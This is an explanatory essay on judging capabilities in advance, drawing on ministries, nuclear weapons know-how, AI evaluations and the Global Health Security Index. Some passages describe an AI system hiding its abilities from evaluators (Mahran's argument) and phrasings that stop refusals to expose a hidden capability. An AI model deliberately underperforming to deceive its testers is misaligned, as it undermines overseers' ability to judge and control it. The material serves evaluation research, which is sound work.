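# Can capability be known before it is tried? Judging in advance what organisations and AI systems can do

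## What it means to be able to do something

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether it could vaccinate a city of one million people within a week of finding a dangerous new infection there. It has never done this, but it has a plan, a list of nurses, some refrigerated lorries and the records of slower campaigns. It needs the answer before the infection comes. People who develop or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar question when they want to know whether a new system could break into a bank's network. Waiting is even worse for them, because the first real attempt could do the damage they fear. Military staffs, aid agencies and anyone who hires a contractor for an unusual job also have to rely on indirect evidence to judge whether a task can be done.

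The ministry wants to know what would happen if it tried to get doses to a million people. This is a different question from whether it will do so, because the infection may never come. Ability also requires more than bare possibility. No law of nature stops a million people from each happening upon a nurse with a spare dose, but nobody would count that as an ability of the ministry.

According to what philosophers call the conditional account of ability, an agent can do something if and only if it would do it if it tried. G. E. Moore gave a version in 1912 with "choose" in place of "try". Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, traces how later writers settled on "try", which requires fewer assumptions about what happens in a mind before it acts.

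Someone who is able to do something can still fail when they try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a good golfer who misses an easy putt, though she presumably had the ability to make it. A natural way to allow for such failures is to define ability as success in a high enough proportion of many tries. How high is partly a matter of choice. In *Feasibility*, Stemplowska (2016) assumes a chance of at least 50 per cent but acknowledges that the right figure may be higher or lower; a ministry facing an epidemic would probably want a higher one. A capability is therefore something an organisation or system would reliably succeed at if it tried, given a stated set of conditions and a stated standard of reliability.

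### What counts as trying, for a machine

A golfer clearly tries to do things, but it is much less clear whether a computer program does. Kittle objects to the conditional account because people also ascribe abilities to particle detectors and asteroids, which have no minds and so cannot try. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin avoid this problem by counting a model as "trying" to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They say the model has the capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across a range of instances when it tries. They work mainly with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which produce text one fragment at a time. The background conditions include the wording of the request and the method for picking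 each next fragment.

Harding and Sharadin offer a simple behavioural test of whether a model is attempting a task. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24 and stay the same when the question is rephrased. A model told to output 57 whatever the question also gets the right answer, but it still outputs 57 after the numbers change. Evaluators discard outputs that fail the test and count successes only among the rest, so refusals are excluded rather than counted as failures. If very few outputs remain, Harding and Sharadin advise caution about any conclusion. They also concede that the test is coarse. In translation, for instance, almost any change to the input changes the task, and sometimes evaluators could tell what the model was doing only by examining its inner workings.

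The account has to meet three requirements, which fit organisations just as well.

Being able to do something means, first, doing it reliably. A laboratory might identify one unknown virus correctly by guessing, but it almost certainly could not identify nineteen out of twenty that way. A lower success rate can be enough when the capability is harmful. A model that gave a working recipe for a poison once in fifty requests would be unreliable by ordinary standards but still a serious worry.

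Competence, the underlying ability, is distinct from performance, which is what is observed on a particular occasion. An ambulance crew that arrives late because the dispatcher sent it to the wrong street has performed badly but is no less able to treat a heart attack. Language models' performance is very sensitive to the prompt. Rephrasing a question or asking the model to work through the steps can turn failure into success. Reliable success in one setting therefore establishes that a model has a capability, but failure in every setting tried so far doesn't rule it out, because the model might succeed in a setting nobody has tried.

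The last requirement is that success must not be a coincidence. Suppose the ministry's vaccination drill finishes on time because the staff knew the date and laid out the doses the night before. That would be very weak evidence of how the ministry would handle an outbreak that comes without notice. Harding and Sharadin describe two similar cases involving language models. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, an early language model, got much of its high score on a test of logical inference by using shortcuts, such as treating a conclusion as valid when it shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples designed to make those shortcuts fail. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a public set of cause-and-effect problems.

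Judging a capability also requires deciding what counts as part of the thing being judged. Harding and Sharadin treat the trained model as the subject and everything around it as background, but they regard this as a convention, and suggest that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may as well count as part of the model. The ministry faces the same choice about the army's lorries. If the army always lends them, they are for practical purposes part of the ministry's capability, but if a general might refuse, the loan is a condition that the ministry ought to state.

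### When nobody can begin

The best-known objection to the conditional account comes from Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm. In Lehrer's example, a man has a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would succeed if he tried to take one, since there is nothing wrong with his arm, but he cannot bring himself to try. On the conditional account, he is able to take the sweet, but most people would say he is not. A ministry could be in the same state if its campaign could start only with a minister's signature and the post was vacant. Harding and Sharadin raise a version for AI, in which a developer trains a model so thoroughly that no request gets it to attempt hate speech. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, but the training seems to have removed the ability.

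Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, reply by adding a step. On their account, someone is able to do a thing if some action is practically available to them and they would do the thing if they tried that action. The man with the phobia has no such action available, so the account now gives the right answer. Harding and Sharadin say they can adopt this amendment. For a language model, they interpret an action's availability as the probability that the model produces text that carries it out.

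Kittle thinks the reply fails. For Mandelkern and his co-authors, an action is available, roughly, if the person could reasonably conclude in favour of doing it. But if the man doesn't know about his phobia, he could think it over, conclude in favour of taking the sweet, and then freeze. Kittle also argues that the extra condition either fails to capture what it is to be able to try, or does capture it and is then already a full account of ability, which makes the "if he tried" part unnecessary.

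This objection to the definition seems hard to answer, but it matters less to someone judging a ministry or a model, who can check both whether it could start and whether it would succeed once started. For AI, the first check is suspect. Harding and Sharadin point out that a small amount of further training easily undoes the usual training against harmful outputs, so a model that never tries today may start trying after a little more training.

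### How an organisation tries

Members of an organisation may want different things, and Stemplowska shows that the simple account goes badly wrong here. Her example is a project in which everyone on Earth who can touch their own nose does so next Tuesday. Nearly all of them would succeed if they all tried, so the simple account absurdly counts the project as highly feasible, more so than a football team carrying out a planned goal. But billions of people have no way to decide on the project together, or even to learn that they are needed for it. Her own account therefore requires that there be incentives to which the members would respond, and that each member be in a position to know either how to do the whole or that their part is called for.

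She isolates the point with a smaller example. Two people sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each has a row of 1,000 numbered buttons, and to save a life they must both press the same number. Each can easily press any button, but if they choose at random, their chance of success is one in 1,000.

*The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions* (Lawford-Smith, 2012) explains a group's ability in terms of its members' abilities. Four removal men can lift a piano because each can take his share of the weight. A harder case is the German military under Hitler, which had the weapons, training and access to him that a coup required. Lawford-Smith concludes that it probably still lacked the ability to stage one, because any soldier who began to plan would soon have confided in an informant and been killed. The case is a collective version of Lehrer's example of the sweet. It also shows that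 members need more than the ability to perform physical tasks. They must also know whom to trust, which part to take and when to start.

The ministry can reasonably be said to have tried when the people with authority to commit it decide to begin, release the money and the stock, and get instructions to the staff. Not every member has to take part. Lawford-Smith distinguishes tasks that need everyone, tasks that need only some smaller number, and tasks in which extra people get in the way. The ministry has still tried if a third of the nurses stay at home, and their absence is part of the result, but it has not tried if the order never goes out. Carrying an order through to the clinics depends largely on *routine*, a repeated pattern of coordinated work through which an organisation keeps and uses its know-how. Some of that know-how is *tacit knowledge*, which staff hold in practice but have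 not written down.

### Which ability, and how often it shows

A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racket and ball has the specific ability to serve. Miles from any court, the same player has only the general ability. A ministry may have the general ability to vaccinate a city but be unable to do it this month because the vaccine has not arrived. This difference matters for claims about AI safety. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the model behind it would keep its general ability to produce them, and only the combination of model and filter would be harmless. A model can also do a particular job without the general skill, if it has memorised the answers to every question it will meet in that job.

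A useful claim about ability names its conditions, because often there are no "normal conditions" to settle which ability is meant. Kittle imagines Mary, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only to heavy metal, and Marty, who can do it only to classical music. Whether either of them "can do it" depends on what is playing. For the ministry, the conditions would be the size of the city, the season and the length of warning. For an AI system, they would be the tools, the computing time and the amount of *elicitation*, the effort testers put into getting its best performance.

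Ability also differs from the tendency to use it. Leaving lucky successes aside, the two combine by multiplication:

chance of doing it = chance of trying × chance of success when trying

Suppose a model attempts a forbidden task in 1 of every 100 requests and succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts. It completes the task in 0.9 per cent of requests, so a tester who counted only completed tasks would call it nearly incapable. Anyone who found a phrasing that stopped the refusals would see it succeed 90 per cent of the time. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human preferences, which developers use to make models polite and harmless, mostly makes models attempt such tasks less often without making their attempts less likely to succeed.

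### Finding out without an attempt

An *attempt*, in the full sense, is carrying out the task itself under the conditions that matter. When that would be too dangerous, too costly or too late, people use substitutes. They can inspect the parts, such as by counting the ministry's nurses and refrigerators or examining what went into a model's training. They can combine such inputs into a *readiness rating*, a score of expected performance. They can make a *partial attempt*, carrying out one stage of the task or a scaled-down or simulated version, as when the ministry vaccinates a single district. They can set a *proxy task*, which is different and safer, and treat the result as a sign of capability at the real task. For example, a virology exam might replace laboratory work with a live virus. They can also forecast from past trends, which is the only option when the system does not yet exist.

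Each substitute leaves a gap between what someone measured and the ability that matters. Harding and Sharadin call this an operationalisation gap when it affects a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. For example, a model that will mostly sort reviews of romantic comedies needs a test with plenty of romantic comedies in it. Harding and Sharadin deny that a benchmark can define a capability, because most capabilities have no benchmark and some are hard to benchmark at all. It would be dangerous to develop a model that might design new pathogens just to measure how well it does so, and nobody can write the answer key for a scientific discovery in advance. When real performance can be observed later, one can measure the gap by *predictive validity*, how closely the earlier scores match the later results. Otherwise, a good test result gives at most a *lower bound*, a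 level the system has shown it can reach. An *upper bound*, a level the system has been shown unable to exceed, is much harder to get.

### The two errors and who pays for them

A judgement of capability can be too high, as when the ministry wrongly believes it can vaccinate the city, or too low, as when it wrongly believes it cannot. Overestimating harms the residents, because the government relied on the campaign and arranged nothing else. Underestimating harms those who bear the burden of an unnecessary alternative, such as shopkeepers and schoolchildren under a lockdown, or taxpayers who fund a second vaccination force.

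If a developer underestimates how much its model can help a criminal, most of the harm falls on strangers who had no say in the release. If it overestimates, the developer loses revenue and its customers lose a useful product. Developers therefore feel overestimates more keenly, so there is reason to watch for underestimates. A common precaution is to look for a *precursor capability*, a weaker ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and to set the warning level low enough to leave a *safety buffer* before harm becomes possible.

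The errors also differ in how easy they are to discover. If the ministry overrates itself, the first real outbreak will expose the mistake. If it underrates itself, it may never find out, because it will not attempt what it believes it cannot do. The reverse is true of a feared capability. People discover that they underestimated it when it causes harm, but an overestimate can go uncorrected indefinitely because nobody dares to release the system.

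## Why inspecting the parts may not settle the question

The ministry can count its nurses, read its plan and check its refrigerated lorries before it vaccinates anyone. But it may miss something that the campaign needs but nobody wrote down, or it may assess every part correctly and still misjudge how the parts will work together.

### Know-how that no document contains

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Most people can pick a friend out of a crowd, for example, but few could describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to do it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) distinguish tacit from explicit knowledge by how each is passed on. Explicit knowledge, the only kind in the ministry's manual, can be put into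 a document or computer file that anyone can copy. Tacit knowledge passes mainly from person to person, as when a parent teaches a child to ride a bicycle.

In the chapter *Skills* of their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter propose that routines are to an organisation what skills are to a person. A pianist cannot list every finger movement in a piece she plays well, and a firm may be just as unable to list everything its staff do to make and deliver a product. Nelson and Winter reject the usual assumption in textbook economics that a firm knows exactly what it can produce from given inputs. In *Bounded Rationality or Skilled Performance?*, Foss (2009) argues that their book is much more about tacit knowledge than about the limits of human reasoning, and that routines stand for know-how specific to one firm.

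The book also treats routines as an organisation's memory. AcaWiki's *An evolutionary theory of economic change* quotes its phrase that firms "remember by doing". A ministry that runs an influenza campaign every autumn retains knowledge such as which clinics open late and whom to ring when a refrigerator breaks. If it stops for ten years, it loses much of that knowledge, even though it still has the manual.

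A routine also does not show why it was adopted. Levitt and March (1988) point out that routines pass on the lessons of experience to people who never had it, but not the history behind those lessons. Perhaps the ministry's checklist says to telephone every clinic the evening before a delivery because a lorry once arrived at a locked gate, but nobody remembers that. A new manager might drop the call to save time, and an inspector looking at the shorter checklist would not know why the call had mattered.

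If this is right, two ministries with identical plans and equipment could differ a lot in ability, and the date of the last campaign would predict performance better than the quality of the plan. Somebody could test that prediction. But the theory is also easy to abuse, because "the routine was missing" will explain any failure afterwards unless an observer can identify the routine before the performance. The orthodox view also works well in some areas. A bakery, for example, probably knows quite exactly how many loaves it can produce. Nelson and Winter admit in *Skills* that they neglected such areas and chose examples to expose the orthodox view's weaknesses.

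People can detect tacit knowledge by watching someone use it. A parent who wants to know whether a child can ride a bicycle only has to watch her ride across the playground. The argument from tacit knowledge counts against judging capability by documents and inventories, but it leaves open how much an observer could learn by watching people work.

### Whether know-how can die out

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if nuclear weapons design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, people who wanted the weapons again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them. They chose nuclear weapons partly because so much of the relevant physics has been public for decades, which makes the know-how seem unlikely to disappear.

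Some of their evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who became its director, thought three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems, according to a reprint of the article in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996). The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, although part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site. The planners understood the physics well but had taken the engineering for granted. For instance, they assumed they could buy one major component from the military, and then had to design most of it themselves.

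The staffing error is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than it may seem, because much of the extra work produced measurements and drawings that people could write down. It mainly shows that the planners' list of tasks was incomplete. Iraq's programme before 1991 is a better test, because Iraq could start from a large published literature. It had money, computing power and a trained workforce, and it bought much of the specialised equipment it needed from Western companies. It still had no weapon by 1991, and one assessment that MacKenzie and Spinardi cite attributes this to a lack of skilled personnel. An inspector with a list of Iraq's purchases might have judged it much closer to success than one who had watched its staff at work. But Iraq also had to produce its own nuclear material, and an Israeli air raid in 1981 had disabled its reactor, so nobody can say how much of the delay came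 from a lack of skill.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that they could not tell from computer models alone whether a design would work, and that judgement came from experience with tests. Many of the designers opposed a ban on testing, so they had a motive to say this. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and neither did the computer specialists, whose own work relied on explicit methods.

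The two sociologists qualify their conclusion. People who know that a thing is possible will look for it with more confidence, and related industries keep some of the skills alive. The sociologists also could not rule out that a cruder design would need much less skill. So even if know-how decays, the next generation can start ahead of where the first one did.

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in the early 1990s, and its weapons laboratories have faced the same question since. Gusterson (2005) describes design teams who worried that even a new glue in an ageing weapon might stop it working. The laboratories now certify the weapons from other evidence. In *Nuclear Stockpile Reliability*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, John Browne, who directed Los Alamos from 1997 to 2003, lists inspection of stored weapons, experiments without nuclear explosions, records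 of old tests and computer simulation. He was replying to two writers who thought the scientific basis for this method was eroding, and he suggested that an independent group should assess how much confidence it deserves. The worry about lost skills has proved partly justified in manufacturing, where American plants had to relearn how to make a material called Fogbank. It is harder to establish whether designers' judgement has decayed in the same way, because the decisive check would be an explosive test.

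Only half of this problem applies to a trained language model. Its know-how is stored in numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy exactly, so it isn't lost when people retire. But nobody can read the weights and list what the model can do. Getting the best out of a model also takes human skill. A tester who has spent months with similar models may know which instructions and tools will help but be unable to write a full guide.

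### Twenty steps that each usually work

Suppose the inspector misses nothing. The campaign has twenty necessary steps, from ordering the vaccine to recording the last dose, and each works 95 per cent of the time. If the steps fail independently, the chance that all of them work is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the campaign would usually fail even though every department deserved a good mark.

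Small errors in marking the departments can also lead to large errors in predicting whether the campaign will succeed. If each of the 20 steps were 99 per cent reliable, the campaign would succeed 82 per cent of the time, but at 90 per cent it would succeed only 12 per cent of the time. Few inspectors could tell a 90 per cent department from a 99 per cent one by looking at it. For the campaign to succeed 95 per cent of the time, every step would have to be about 99.7 per cent reliable.

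These figures all assume that steps fail independently, but real steps often share causes of failure. If the only thing that goes wrong is a power cut that stops everything, all twenty steps succeed or fail together and the campaign works 95 per cent of the time. Dependence can also lower the success rate. Suppose the twenty steps are deliveries to twenty clinics on the same morning, and the ministry has only nineteen lorries. If the clinics take turns going without, each gets its delivery on 95 per cent of days, but all twenty never get theirs on the same day. An inspector who knew the exact reliability of every step could therefore say only that the reliability of the whole lay somewhere between 0 and 95 per cent.

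| What links the twenty steps, each 95 per cent reliable at the first try | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| Nineteen lorries for twenty clinics | 0% |
| Nothing; they fail independently | 36% |
| Independent, with one retry that works half the time | 60% |
| A shared cause stops everything 3% of the time; other failures are independent | 64% |
| Independent, with one retry that works 95% of the time | 95% |
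| One shared cause accounts for every failure | 95% |

Retries help only if a later attempt can succeed where the first failed. A driver who took a wrong turning can go back, but sending a second lorry won't help if the bridge has collapsed. Retries also take time, and the ministry has only a week. A computer program may face no such limit. If it had a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, and could make a hundred independent attempts before anyone noticed, it would get in more than 99 per cent of the time. A system with a low success rate per attempt can therefore be harmless or dangerous, depending on how many attempts it gets.

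In many cases, software parts that looked sound have failed in combination. In February 1991 an American Patriot battery failed to track a missile heading for Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and 28 soldiers died. MacKenzie recounts that investigators traced the failure to an error of 0.0001 per cent in how the software represented time. Most people checking a clock would accept an error that small. MacKenzie also describes how the computer scientist David Benson asked colleagues to name a real-time computer system that had worked adequately when people other than its developers first used it for real. Benson received only one suggestion, which others disputed. He had asked informally, on electronic bulletin boards, so the response is weak evidence of how often such systems fail in first use.

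A system can also be more reliable than its parts if its designers expected the parts to fail. MacKenzie reports that computer failures had killed fewer people than such stories would suggest. He thinks this is almost certainly because designers distrusted software and surrounded it with mechanical locks and backup systems.

### What a failed test leaves open

A success gives a lower bound on ability, but a failure does not give an upper bound in the same way. If the ministry tried to vaccinate a million people in a week and reached 400,000, it might have reached more with soldiers to help or a simpler form to fill in.

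*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes this argument about AI and concludes that tests should not be the main assurance of safety. Its best example is a computer security test called CyberSecEval 2, in which the model GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of software flaws of a common type. Another project, Naptime, gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and it exploited 71 per cent of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The 5 per cent had therefore measured the testers' set-up as much as the model. The paper adds that a model that can do only some stages of a task might learn the others from material it reads while working.

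A failed test can be good evidence that a model lacks a skill, so Barnett and Thiergart go a little too far if they mean that failed tests are almost no evidence at all. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking it equally likely that a model has some skill or lacks it. If the tests would reveal the skill only 20 per cent of the time when it is there, a failure should lower the evaluator's estimate that the model has it from 50 to 44 per cent. If they would reveal it 90 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall to 9 per cent. A failure after months of serious effort is therefore much better evidence than a failure after an afternoon. But Barnett and Thiergart seem right that nobody has a principled way to tell how close the testers came to the model's best performance.

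Tests for deliberate misuse by people have less to establish, because evaluators need to find only what an attacker could get a model to do, not everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle if evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out a model's capabilities, since attackers might lack the evaluators' tools or access. They doubt that current tests meet this standard, and evaluators lose most of their advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights.

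A system that hides its ability poses another problem, because more effort from the testers may not help. Mahran (2026) gives a formal argument about this case in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a single-author preprint dated October. The argument begins with what each party can tell apart. For example, a judge might read only the final digit of a worked solution. An examinee that notices both the digit and whether the reasoning is valid can act as if it had seen only the digit, and the judge will get the same replies as from an examinee that really sees only the digit. But an examinee that misreads every 8 as a 3 must reply to both digits in the same way, so a judge who asks about both will catch it.

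In general, an examinee can ignore differences it detects but can't respond to ones it doesn't. If it passes every test the judge can mark, it can therefore tell apart everything the judge can, and possibly much more. Pressing the examinee harder does not raise this minimum, but a judge who read its reasoning could set a higher one. Mahran concludes that anyone who infers from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume the model is cooperating.

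The proof needs strong assumptions. A reply must depend only on what the examinee perceives in the current question, and the same question must always get the same reply. Any two inputs must be either completely distinguishable or not distinguishable at all. To be sure of the minimum, the judge must try every possible input. The examinee can hide what it sees only if it knows how the judge sees and can work out the right pretence. Mahran also allows for random replies, and shows that an examinee who cannot tell two questions apart would then pass on both at most one time in four.

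The result is also limited to telling inputs apart, which is necessary for doing a task but far from sufficient. A program that copies its input passes Mahran's central test, because the judge accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from what it sent. The theorem proves that a perfect pretence exists, but not that any actual system would find or use it, so it is not evidence that today's models conceal much. Nor does the result cover further training, which produces a different system that may stop pretending.

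Organisations can hold back too. If a hospital's target for next year depends on this year's result, it has a reason not to show everything it can do. An inspector who counts only completed operations will have trouble telling whether the hospital is holding back or can't do more.

### Where prediction from the parts works

Engineers routinely predict how a structure will behave before anyone builds it. If a shelf sags 2 millimetres under a row of books and 3 millimetres under a lamp, it will sag about 5 millimetres under both, provided the loads are small enough for the wood to spring back. The effects can be added because neither load changes what the other does. This method fails when the parts respond to each other. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in 2000, pedestrians adjusted their steps to its slight sway, which made it sway more.

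The Los Alamos project badly misjudged its staffing, but before any test its physicists correctly calculated that an atomic bomb would be at least a thousand times as powerful as a chemical one. The chemist George Kistiakowsky argued at the time that it would be only a tenth as effective. MacKenzie and Spinardi credit the physicists' success to nuclear physics that was already well established by 1943. The physicists had no comparably reliable laws for how many people it takes to solve a string of unfamiliar engineering problems.

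Even predictions based on good laws have some error when many processes interact. Weapons designers interviewed decades later called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured explosive energy came within 25 per cent of it. Whether that is accurate enough depends on how far the expected result is from the level that matters. It would be enough to judge whether the device would work at all, but perhaps not for a design with little margin.

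Physical limits can also set upper bounds, which failed tests do not. If the country has 600,000 doses and each resident needs one, the ministry cannot vaccinate a million people, however skilled its nurses are. Some limits on AI systems are just as firm. A password made of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need more than ten trillion years to go through them all. Mahran's argument also implies that a system that receives only written transcripts cannot tell apart two speakers who said the same words.

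But a limit of this kind usually applies to only one method. The ministry might borrow doses from a neighbouring country, and an intruder might persuade an employee to reveal the password. To show that a physical limit also limits what someone can achieve, the inspector has to rule out every other method, so the calculation removes less uncertainty than it seemed to.

### What a successful attempt proves

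Even a successful attempt would not end the argument, because it would show only that the task is possible, not that the ministry would succeed reliably. Suppose the ministry ran thirty campaigns under the same conditions and every one succeeded. If the true failure rate were 9.5 per cent, thirty successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. So at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, the record rules out only failure rates above roughly 10 per cent. A single success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent, and it would take 299 successes without a failure to rule out rates above 1 per cent.

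A ministry cannot run thirty emergency campaigns to find out whether it can run one, but testing the parts can work surprisingly well. If the twenty steps are independent and each behaves in the campaign as it does alone, thirty flawless tests of every step support the same limit of about 10 per cent on the whole campaign's chance of failure. This is because the chance of getting that record is the campaign's reliability raised to the thirtieth power, exactly as it would be for thirty full campaigns. Full campaigns would also check the two assumptions, and would reveal the missing twentieth lorry, which tests of one clinic at a time would not.

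Any record of success also becomes weaker evidence over time. If organisations remember by doing, thirty successes ten years ago are weaker evidence of what the ministry can do now than five last year, especially if the people who ran the earlier campaigns have left. A language model's tools and the networks it works on change even when nobody changes its weights.

### When an inspection should be enough

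Prediction from the parts should work best when reliable laws or long records cover the conditions of the task, and when the parts affect each other little or have already worked together. The list of parts has to include people who have practised recently and their equipment. A wide margin also helps, because the estimates can then be somewhat wrong without changing the answer. A ministry that vaccinated 900,000 people in eight days last autumn, and still has the same staff and suppliers, has good reason to think it could vaccinate 500,000 in a week. Its reason is much weaker if the new vaccine needs colder storage than its lorries provide.

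To predict that something *cannot* happen, an inspector needs either a limit that applies to every available route or tests by people at least as good at finding a way as anyone who will try later. If the system might be hiding what it can do, the inspector also needs evidence that does not depend on how it chooses to behave. A prediction about an AI system must also state how many attempts it covers. A developer who adds a web browser after the tests has changed the system and needs to test it again.

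## Readiness ratings compared with later performance

An inspector who has counted a ministry's nurses and read its plan can turn the findings into a score. Governments and lenders like scores because they can compare countries or years without doing their own inspections. Researchers and auditors have checked whether such scores predicted later performance in national pandemic preparedness, the Afghan army and police, and two American mortgage companies.

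### The country that came first

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, about two months before the first reports of COVID-19. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, produced it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. They used public documents and statistics to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The 34 indicators covered areas such as laboratories, written emergency plans and political stability. The average score was about 40. The United States came first with 83.5, the United Kingdom second with 77.9, and New Zealand joint 35th with 54.0.

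Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, compared the index scores of 36 mostly rich countries with their coronavirus records up to 15 May 2020. They ranked each country on cases per million people, deaths per million, tests per thousand, and recoveries as a share of known cases, then averaged the four ranks. New Zealand came first. The United States came 32nd, the United Kingdom 35th, and the Netherlands, which had the third-highest score on the index, came last. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no consistent relation, so countries that ranked higher for preparedness tended to do worse.

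Two of the four measures are unreliable. A country that tests more people finds more cases. The recovery rates in the paper's table include 0.45 per cent for the United Kingdom and 124 per cent for New Zealand, which must reflect differences in record-keeping.

Deaths are a better measure, but the result was similar. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider and colleagues, 2020) reports a correlation of 0.31 between the index and deaths per million in the first months of the pandemic, so higher scores went with somewhat more deaths. The correlation was 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, a separate assessment scheme run by the World Health Organization (WHO). The two ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, which shows only that both sets of assessors gave credit for much the same things.

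The result also depended on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates in the major countries of the European Union plus the United Kingdom. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021, when higher scores went with lower death rates, as expected of a preparedness rating. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute the association between higher scores and higher death rates largely to high-scoring countries' older populations and earlier epidemics, and to differences in how countries classified deaths.

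### Counting the deaths again

Comparing deaths per head is unfair to countries that count their dead carefully and to countries with many old people, who are much more likely to die of COVID-19. For example, two hypothetical countries might each have a million people, with 200,000 over 65 in the first and only 50,000 in the second. If the disease killed 1 per cent of people over 65 and 0.05 per cent of everyone else, as in some reference country, we would expect 2,400 deaths in the first and 975 in the second. If 1,800 people actually die in the first and 1,200 in the second, the first has done better than expected and the second worse, although the first has more deaths per head. If the second country also records only one death in ten, its official total is 120, and the first country's reported death rate is fifteen times as high.

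High-scoring countries are mostly rich, and rich countries tend to have older populations and better records of deaths. Both distortions make high scorers look worse than they were, and together they can make high scores appear linked to worse outcomes when the real link is to better ones.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both in 183 countries. To deal with unrecorded deaths, they used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. The estimates came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, and covered 2020 and 2021. To deal with age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had at American death rates:

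comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over age groups of (US COVID-19 death rate × number of people)

A ratio above 1 means that a country did worse than the United States would have done with the same mix of ages. Before the age correction, the correlation between the index and excess deaths per head was 0.11, too small to distinguish from no relation. After the correction, it was −0.39. Among countries with similar income per head, a score 5 points higher was associated with a ratio about 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79. The main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, which its makers could have adjusted after seeing the pandemic, but the 2019 edition gave nearly the same results.

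*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports a larger change from correcting for missing data than from correcting for age, which made most of the difference in the previous study. After allowing for income, the researchers found that a 10 per cent higher score went with a death rate 1.03 times as high over the first 300 days, based on reported deaths. The figure fell to 0.93 when they added the missing deaths and to 0.90 when they also adjusted for age. The margin of error on the last figure ran from 0.81 to 1.00, so the data only just rule out no relation.

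The corrected result depends heavily on which death estimates are used. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's figures with those of WHO or The Economist, the relation disappeared. The three sets differ most in countries that scored below 40 on the index, where IHME's estimates are generally two to three times WHO's. Few of those countries register deaths reliably, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues defend IHME's figures by arguing that the other two groups seem to rely more on reported deaths, and they cite a study of bodies in Zambia that found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. This defence is reasonable, but if a model infers high mortality from signs of a weak health system, the model itself creates some of the relation between mortality and preparedness. Three of the eight authors also worked for the Nuclear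 Threat Initiative, so a replication by outsiders would be useful.

The reversed relation in the early studies probably arose mostly from differences in age, timing and unrecorded deaths. It is less clear how well the index predicted outcomes in countries without good death registers. Even a correlation of −0.39 leaves about 85 per cent of the variation between countries unexplained. After all the corrections, the United States still ranked only 41st of 57 high-income countries.

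### What in the index did the predicting

The parts of the index most directly about emergencies were among the worst predictors. Ledesma and colleagues found a correlation of −0.03 between the mortality ratio and a country's score for emergency response operations, and −0.12 for whether it exercised its response plans. The second score covers only whether a country holds exercises, not what a good exercise can reveal. The correlation was −0.59 for the risk environment category, which covers politics, infrastructure and social conditions, and −0.60 for government effectiveness, one measure within that category. Government effectiveness alone therefore predicted deaths better than the whole index did. The risk environment was also the only category whose relation with deaths held when WHO's and The Economist's figures were used instead.

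So a good part of the index's success may come from measuring how well a country is governed in general. That is still useful to someone who wants a forecast, but less useful to a health minister deciding whether to buy laboratory equipment. Governance also helps explain the American result, since the United States ranked 19th for risk environment in 2019 despite ranking first overall. A country with excellent laboratories can still get poor results if its regions follow different policies and its officials give conflicting advice.

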